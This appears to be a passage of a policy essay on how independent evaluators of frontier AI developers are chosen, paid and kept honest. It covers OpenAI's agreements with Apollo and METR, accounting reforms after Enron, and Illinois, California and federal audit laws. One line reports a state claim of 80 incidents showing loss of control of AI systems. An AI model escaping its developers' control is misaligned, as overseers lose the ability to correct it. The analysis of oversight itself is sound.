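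Requiring some confirmation is reasonable because employees repeat rumours and misunderstand systems they don't work on, much as the resident of Mongbwalu described ammunition he had only heard about. Company auditors also ask managers to confirm important statements in writing, and if managers refuse, an auditor normally cannot give the accounts a clean opinion. Apollo could likewise decline to support a claim if OpenAI refused to attest to something that might contradict it. The agreement seems to allow this, since Apollo controls its conclusions.

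The rule protects the engineer less. By asking OpenAI to attest, Apollo would reveal that somebody had mentioned the nine days. If only three of the employees OpenAI had authorised to speak to Apollo knew about the gap, OpenAI could probably guess who it was. Apollo should therefore look for other evidence first and, if it needs an attestation, include the question in a long list of others. An employee who remembered the October dismissals might still say nothing.

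An employee outside the authorised group has even less privacy. If she contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This lets OpenAI try to stop a leak of unrelated secrets, but it also means an employee cannot warn Apollo about her manager through the agreed channel without the company finding out.

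### Is this employee-level access?

Critics say that OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. An employee who had no Slack account and could discuss company information only with pre-approved colleagues would struggle to do her job.

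OpenAI's own descriptions support much of this criticism. The company says assessors receive access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". In a footnote quoted by Mother Jones, it acknowledges that METR's assessment will be "less expansive" than the one METR proposed in October. Mother Jones has a reason to be unsympathetic, because its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but here it is quoting OpenAI's own words.

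Limiting METR to one training run may matter more than the missing Slack account. California sued OpenAI in the week of the announcement, and the state's attorney general said 80 incidents had shown a loss of control, according to ITPro. In its first phase, METR can investigate such incidents only if they belong to the run OpenAI agreed to open. Apollo's work on internal use may cover some of the other incidents, but only for the models and periods in its agreement.

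TheZvi welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily and chose credible partners. He also notes that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger pledge. The accord is much easier to keep because it does not specify how independent evaluation should work.

OpenAI replied to the criticism that embedded evaluations have no standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. This softens the restriction, but OpenAI can still refuse. The right to ask would be more useful if OpenAI had to give a reason for refusing and Apollo could publish the number of refusals. Apollo does have "meta-transparency" rights, which let it publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded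 Evaluations* (2026) describes these rights as essential.

These rights may be the best part of the agreement. Apollo can list the questions it was unable to assess, so readers should at least learn which parts of OpenAI it did not see, though they will not learn what was there. METR has also promised to describe the scope, access and limits of its work at Anthropic, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

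### How far do trade secrets justify the limits?

The companies have good reason to worry that an embedded evaluator could leak their secrets to a competitor. METR works inside Anthropic and is about to assess OpenAI, and each company would like to know how the other trains its models. A researcher who learns a useful method at one could unintentionally reveal it at the other, just by asking a well-informed question.

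Publishing the details of a safeguard can also help people get around it. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, makes this point in its report on third-party assessments and adds that few organisations can yet do such assessments rigorously and securely. The report describes developers as engaging assessors at the times and depths most likely to give meaningful results. This is sensible if the developer wants the truth, but it also lets the developer decide when it is assessed and how closely.

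These arguments justify some restrictions better than others. Slack contains customer information, private matters and discussions of unrelated projects, so a company has a reasonable case for excluding most of it, though perhaps not the channels where staff discuss safety incidents. It has a weaker case for choosing which employees an evaluator can meet. OpenAI plans to show Apollo code, training data and models' reasoning, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator trusted with those can presumably talk to staff under the same confidentiality agreement. Anthropic has the same rivals and concerns about leaks, but encourages its staff to talk to METR.

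A company can guard against leaks without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. Anthropic, for example, has given up its veto over METR's findings but kept the right to redact secrets. OpenAI may still have reason to start more cautiously, because it is working with four organisations and Anthropic started with one team of six. Anthropic's example is also very recent, and OpenAI's caution would look wiser if METR's staff leaked something valuable in their first year.

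A ban on working for two developers at once could make an evaluator less independent if it covered the whole organisation. METR, for example, would have to choose one developer and would then depend on it for all its embedded work. If the ban only kept the same person from working inside both companies, METR could easily comply by using separate teams.

With the same 60% chance of losing a client, the honesty condition implies that an evaluator working equally with two developers gains from honesty when the chance of exposure is above 30%. If a ban on working with both limits it to one, the chance must be above 60%. The ban would protect each developer's secrets from the other, but it would double the chance of exposure needed to keep the evaluator honest.

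## Who should choose, pay and discipline AI evaluators?

A developer that gives an evaluator good terms this year can withdraw them next year. A law could make some of those terms permanent and settle who picks the evaluator, who pays, and what happens to an evaluator that files a false report.

Researchers and lawmakers have considered four main designs. The developer can choose and pay its own evaluator under professional rules. Developers can pay into a common fund, with a neutral body assigning the evaluators. A government institute can do the evaluations itself, or private firms can compete for the work under licences the state can revoke. Each design gives power to somebody, such as a fund's administrators or a licensing official, whom developers then have a reason to influence.

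### When the developer chooses and pays

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed rules for this design. Several of its 48 authors work for evaluators, including METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain work if developers adopted the proposal.

The proposal grades audits by how far a reader can rely on them. At level 1, which the best current work reaches, an auditor spends a few weeks testing one system and takes most of what the company says on trust. At level 2, the auditor spends months at the company, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests. This should expose sloppiness and cherry-picked results, but not a determined fraud. At level 3, the auditor stays for years and can examine anything. Level 4 is meant to catch deliberate deception, such as a hidden training run, and might be strong enough to verify an agreement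 between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the most advanced. They consider level 3 very difficult today and level 4 infeasible. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and higher levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain.

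The independence rules also get stricter at each level. At level 1, auditors must disclose their conflicts of interest. At level 2, they must also wait before moving between an audit firm and a company it audits, and the firm must not rely too heavily on one client. At level 3, someone other than the assessed company must pay for the audit. The proposal therefore lets developers pay only for audits at levels 1 and 2, which could not detect a serious attempt to deceive the auditor.

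In other industries, a client that provides more than 10% or 15% of an audit firm's yearly fees counts as a threat to its independence. If the client provides 15% and the chance of losing it is 60%, as before, honest reporting is the more profitable choice once the chance of exposure is above 9%. Such a limit is hard to meet with few clients. An evaluator that worked only for five developers, in equal shares, would get 20% of its fees from each, and it would need seven to get below 15%. Brundage and colleagues concede that AI may need a higher limit. An evaluator could also find other customers, but selling consultancy to make up the difference would create other conflicts of interest.

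They are stricter about shares. A lead auditor should own none directly in the company she audits and should disclose any she holds through an index fund. Other team members may own shares if they disclose them, because many frontier AI experts do and former employees of a private company often cannot sell theirs quickly. Someone who has recently left a developer could work as a subcontractor on a narrow technical question.

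This exception could matter a great deal. If the only person on the team who understands bioweapons owns shares in the developer, her part of the report may determine whether the model is judged safe to release. The lead auditor would sign the report without being able to check that part.

Illinois enacted a simpler version of this design in July 2026, when the governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). From January 2028, a frontier developer with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must hire an auditor every year to check whether it has complied with the act's rules on safety frameworks, including whether it has followed its own framework. The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result.

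The auditor has a right to all the materials she reasonably needs, which makes her less dependent on the developer for access. But the act does not limit how much revenue an audit firm can earn from one developer or require developers to change auditors.

The developer also redacts the report before sending it to the state. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to the full version, so an official who suspects that a developer has removed the worst finding may have to ask the developer for it. The act does exempt full versions held by the state from public-records requests, so its drafters seem to have expected officials to obtain some.

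### What accounting learned after Enron

American company audits are the best test of this design, because Congress kept it after the Enron scandal and tried to repair it. Companies still pay their auditors under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the act banned audit firms from selling audit clients many other services, including bookkeeping, valuations, internal auditing and the design of financial computer systems. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor, so a finance director can no longer replace a troublesome auditor on his own.

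Under the ban, Andersen would still have earned $25 million from Enron for the audit, and perhaps some fees for tax work, instead of $52 million in total. A partner whose career depends on one client would still have a lot to lose, which may partly explain why studies disagree about how much consulting fees mattered.

Auditing rules in the United States also forbid most business partnerships between an audit firm and its client. An accounting firm could not promote an audit client's products the way Accenture promotes Anthropic's. The Illinois act forbids only a "financial interest", which it does not define, so a court might have to decide whether such a partnership counts as one.

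Sarbanes-Oxley also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the largest audit firms every year and smaller ones at least every three years. It can fine firms or bar them from auditing listed companies. Its inspectors choose particular audits and go through the auditors' files. This is a partial back-check, since the inspectors do not usually go to the client's warehouse and count the stock again.

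The inspections seem to have helped. Some foreign governments refused to let PCAOB inspectors in, so Phillip Lamoreaux could compare auditors of US-listed foreign companies that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. In a 2016 article, he found that the first group gave more warnings that a company might fail and reported more weaknesses in financial controls. Countries that refuse inspectors may differ in other ways, but more warnings are what one would expect if inspection made auditors less afraid of upsetting clients, or more afraid of the inspectors.

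Brandon Gipper, Christian Leuz and Mark Maffett studied the effect of inspecting audit firms by using differences in when each firm's inspections began. In 2020 they reported that share prices responded more strongly to a company's earnings after inspections of its auditor began. Investors apparently trusted the figures more, although this doesn't prove the figures had become more accurate.

Inspection has not eliminated poor audits. PCAOB inspectors found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46% of the audits inspected in 2023 and 39% in 2024. Inspectors tend to choose risky audits, so the share among all audits is probably lower.

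The PCAOB has also had trouble protecting its own independence. Between 2015 and 2017, former PCAOB staff who had moved to the audit firm KPMG obtained secret lists of the audits that inspectors planned to review. KPMG then revised some of its files, which can undo much of the benefit of inspection even if only a few lists leak. In 2019 KPMG admitted the facts and paid $50 million to settle with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

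Politicians can threaten the PCAOB too. Listed companies and brokers fund it through a compulsory levy, so no company can punish it by withholding money. But the SEC appoints its members, and in 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB, though the proposal failed in the Senate.

Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI auditors. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government could easily capture it. The board would also include many people from outside both AI and auditing, to make capture by industry harder. Brundage and colleagues suggest that inspectors could repeat an audit with the same access as the original auditor. The law would then have to give those inspectors a right of entry, because otherwise a developer could choose which audits they repeat by refusing them access.

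Inspection may also reduce the number of auditors. Mark DeFond and Clive Lennox found that more than 600 small audit firms left the market after Sarbanes-Oxley, and that those firms had tended to do worse work. American accounting still had enough firms without them, but AI evaluation has far fewer organisations, so strict inspection might leave some developers without anyone qualified to evaluate them.

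### A common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose to stop developers from hiring evaluators directly. Each leading developer would pay 0.05% of its investment in building general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million by their figures, into a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would choose and pay the evaluators. Evaluators would have to move to a different developer after a set period.

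At the low end, one developer's contribution would pay for about ten level 2 audits at the minimum price. Evaluators would no longer need to please that developer to earn their fees, but they would still need its cooperation, since paying into a fund does not oblige a company to give them access to its files. Koivula and Tlaie therefore also propose a protected channel for reporting interference and sanctions for companies that retaliate.

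Developers could still try to capture the fund. If contributions are voluntary and four developers each provide a quarter of its money, any one of them could threaten to leave over an evaluator it dislikes. The fund's administrators would then face much the same choice as Ban Ki-moon faced over the coalition in Yemen. A compulsory levy, like the one that supports the PCAOB, would remove this threat.

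Developers could also gain influence less obviously, through the rules on who qualifies as an evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie want industry, academics and nonprofits to help write these rules, and suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, should start the fund. Developers know better than most what an evaluator needs to understand. But a rule that sounds technical, such as a demand for very expensive security, could exclude a small evaluator that asks awkward questions.

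The United States came close to creating a similar system for credit ratings after the financial crisis. In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for Senator Al Franken's plan for bonds built from pools of loans. A board made up mostly of investor representatives would have chosen the agency that gave each bond its first rating. Issuers would still have paid for that rating and could have bought others.

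The final law, the Dodd-Frank Act, told the SEC to study the plan and then set up an assignment system if that would serve the public interest. The SEC published its study in December 2012 and held a public discussion in May 2013, but it never wrote the rule, so we cannot tell from this case whether assignment would have made ratings more accurate. The plan's history shows how easily a reform can disappear when legislators put off the central decision and public anger fades in the meantime.

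Opponents of the plan reasonably objected that an agency with a guaranteed share of the work has less reason to improve, and that investors might treat an assigned agency's rating as officially approved. Franken's board could have answered the first objection by giving more work to agencies with accurate records. This is feasible for ratings because they can be checked against defaults across thousands of bonds. An AI catastrophe may never happen even if an evaluator was wrong about the risk, so a fund for AI evaluators would have to judge accuracy mainly through back-checks.

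### How many evaluators does a lottery need?

In Gujarat, where random assignment was part of a package that made audits more honest, the researchers had 42 audit firms in the first year and plants that mostly needed the same tests. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time for organisations dedicated to evaluating the safety of frontier AI. These people also specialise, so someone who can tell whether a model would help to make a virus may know little about whether it deceives its developer. If only three organisations can judge the biological risks and one has just advised the developer, only two are available for random assignment.

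A small pool also makes each rejection more powerful. Suppose evaluators are picked at random, a third of them are strict, and the developer knows which. If the developer can reject the first pick on security grounds, then with 42 evaluators, 14 of them strict, the chance that a strict one gets the job falls from 33% to 11%. With three evaluators, one of them strict, it falls to zero.

Assigning auditors from a small pool can also lead to late audits, as it has for English councils. One body appoints auditors for nearly all of these councils and sets the fees, so they cannot shop for a lenient firm. But few firms want the work. By the deadline in September 2023, auditors had finished only about 1% of the audits for the previous financial year. Low fees and tougher regulation also contributed to the delays. A late audit of a council's accounts is still useful, but a developer may have replaced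 an AI model by the time a late evaluation of it appears.

Back-checks would need fewer people than assigning every evaluator by lottery. Each developer could keep its usual evaluator, and a neutral body would pick a fifth of the findings at random for another organisation to retest. This would make inaccurate findings more likely to be exposed, but a developer could still drop an evaluator for reporting honestly.

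The pool of evaluators can also grow. Brundage and colleagues suggest training and accrediting academics, including graduate students, many of whom already have the technical skills. Some of those students will hope to work for a developer later, so this would not avoid conflicts of interest over future jobs.

### Evaluation by a government institute

A government institute doesn't need developers' fees, and officials can read secret intelligence about how criminals or foreign states misuse AI. According to Brundage and colleagues, Britain's AI Security Institute reports more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in annual funding, which makes it much larger than any of the nonprofits. But no British law requires developers to give it access to unreleased models, so it depends on their permission, much as METR does.

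The institute's own government may also want something from the developers. In February 2025 Britain announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using its models in public services, and OpenAI signed a similar agreement that July. The department that signed both also runs the institute, so a report that embarrassed Anthropic would now embarrass the department too. None of this shows that ministers have changed a finding.

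The American evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to promote American business. In September 2025 it published an unfavourable assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and the Commerce Secretary presented this as evidence that American AI was dominant. The findings may be correct, but a national institute's findings deserve more caution when they match what its government would like to be true, whether they favour an American company or criticise a Chinese one.

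Congress has separated promotion from inspection before. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until a 1974 law created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission as a separate regulator. The new agency still had lapses, such as the one at the Davis-Besse plant. Separation removes some of an inspector's reasons to protect the industry, but her superiors still answer to politicians who want cheap electricity.

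### Licensed verifiers that compete

The think tank Fathom has promoted a design in which the government licenses private "independent verification organisations" that compete for work. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators would come to depend on large AI companies for revenue and start "rubber-stamping stuff".

Licences alone may not prevent this. New York licenses the garages that test cars' emissions, but drivers can still choose the more lenient ones.

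In September 2026 California adopted part of Fathom's idea. California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of an earlier version of the bill, lists Fathom as the bill's source. The text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) gives a state agency until 2028 to write the criteria for designating verifiers and the procedures for suspending them. A verifier may take payment at market rates from the company it assesses if the amount does not depend on the result. It should not depend on the company for its operations or management. If the agency applied that test strictly, it might exclude an evaluator that works from the developer's offices with free use of the developer's models.

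Companies do not have to hire a verifier. One reason to do so is that a court can consider an audit as evidence if somebody sues over harm caused by the company's AI. The law requires verifiers to report each year on their methods and funding, but not on the result of each assessment. A developer could therefore hire three verifiers and show the court only the most favourable report, much as bond issuers shopped for ratings.

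The law also requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies, as well as safety experts. Rivals may expose one another's self-serving suggestions, but they all gain if the criteria are easy to meet.

A companion law, AB 1405, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California will open a public register of AI auditors by 2029, and only registered auditors will be able to sell the audits that the law covers. They must not discuss employment with a company while auditing it. This rule is stricter than AEF-1's question about current employment, and it would rule out job talks like those METR disclosed in November if the law covered that kind of assessment.

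Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have barred an auditor from joining a company for 12 months after auditing it, and from auditing a company that had employed her in the previous 12 months. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* records that industry associations opposed one version of the bill. The final summary lists neither ban. An auditor can therefore audit a company while hoping to work there, and apply for a job as soon as she signs the report.

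Anthropic and OpenAI supported the two California laws. A responsible company might want its rivals to face the same scrutiny, so this support does not show that the laws are weak. But SB 813 imposes no new duty on a developer that chooses not to hire a verifier, so a developer gives up very little by supporting it.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further. The bill has sponsors from both parties and was still in committee when LegiScan's *US HB9925* recorded its status. Large developers would hire an auditor each year to check that they followed their own safety frameworks, much as in Illinois. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need licensed verifiers to assess whether those frameworks were good enough.

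An official in the Commerce Department would license verifiers. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it was independent of the whole AI industry, not only of the company it assessed. This requirement would address conflicts of interest from friendships and future jobs better than a rule about one client. But if the official applied the requirement strictly, it could exclude many of the people who know how to do the work.

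The bill's most original provision ties the licence to outcomes. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophe, unless the verifier had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice. This raises L in the honesty condition, which is what a verifier loses if exposed. Fathom, which helped to draft the bill, praises the power to revoke a licence when a verifier's work fails in practice.

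This rule could also reward excessive caution. A verifier could protect its licence by listing every weakness it could think of, knowing that the developer would fix only some of them. The official would then have to decide whether a warning buried in a long report counted, and what was adequate, which the bill defines as a model's expected benefits outweighing its catastrophic risk. An official who wanted to protect a verifier, or the developer that hired it, could defend almost any answer.

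An earlier draft of the federal plan shielded verifiers from liability, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*. Such a shield is attractive because, as Brundage and colleagues explain, a small evaluator may refuse to examine the most dangerous systems if one lawsuit could bankrupt it. But if nobody can sue a dishonest verifier, losing its licence may be almost the only penalty it faces.

CNBC reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act's provision on verifiers and prefers federal requirements to state ones. The bill would also prevent states from imposing new audit duties on frontier developers, according to BillTrack50. States could then not easily make up for weak enforcement of the federal rules by the Commerce Department. A post on the forum LessWrong complains in its title that the FRONTIER Act "barely creates its implementing office."

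### What the rules require

Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. Brundage and colleagues note that this commitment applies only as far as a developer can find qualified evaluators. There are so few that developers might often have an excuse to skip outside evaluation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing makes it easier for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act.

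The White House Accord encourages companies to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed it. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

| Rule | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What independence means | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer | No financial interest in each other; fee not tied to the result | Up to $1 million for the developer, then $3 million for each later violation |
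| California SB 813 | The developer, if it wants a verifier | The developer may pay, at market rates | No operational or management dependence; fee not tied to the result | Verifier can lose its designation |
| California AB 1405 | The register does not assign auditors | The register does not set audit fees | No relationship likely to impair objectivity; no job talks during the audit | Removal from the register and referral to the attorney general |
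| EU code of practice | The developer | Left to the developer | An independent, external and qualified evaluator, if the developer can find one | None for breaking the code alone; fines for breaking the AI Act |
| White House Accord | The company | Not specified | An "independent external" auditor or evaluator | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | The developer hires the compliance auditor; licensed verifiers compete | The developer may pay the compliance auditor | Auditor: no financial interest in the developer, or the reverse. Verifier: independent of the AI industry | Verifier can lose its licence; fines of up to $10 million for defying emergency orders |

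None of these rules gives a neutral body the job of assigning evaluators. Anthropic has said it favours pooled or government funding in the long term, but the laws it has supported let the assessed company pay.

The Illinois act fines developers but sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a false report. A developer that skips its first audit risks a fine of up to $1 million, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a level 2 audit to cost. For a company with billions in revenue, bad publicity would probably matter more than either sum.

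Taking away an evaluator's licence is a much heavier punishment, but regulators may hesitate to impose it. After Arthur Andersen collapsed, four large firms audited most big American companies. In 2005, prosecutors let KPMG pay $456 million over illegal tax shelters without a trial, and many observers thought they were afraid of reducing the four firms to three. A licensing official with only three competent AI verifiers would have the same reason to hesitate, and the verifiers would know it. According to PolicyRisk, the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's auditors to monitor whether the market had enough capacity. This would at least warn the official of a shortage.

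A regulator could more easily punish the person responsible and let the rest of the organisation keep working. The Illinois act already requires the lead auditor to sign the report, but it gives no official the power to stop that auditor from signing another.
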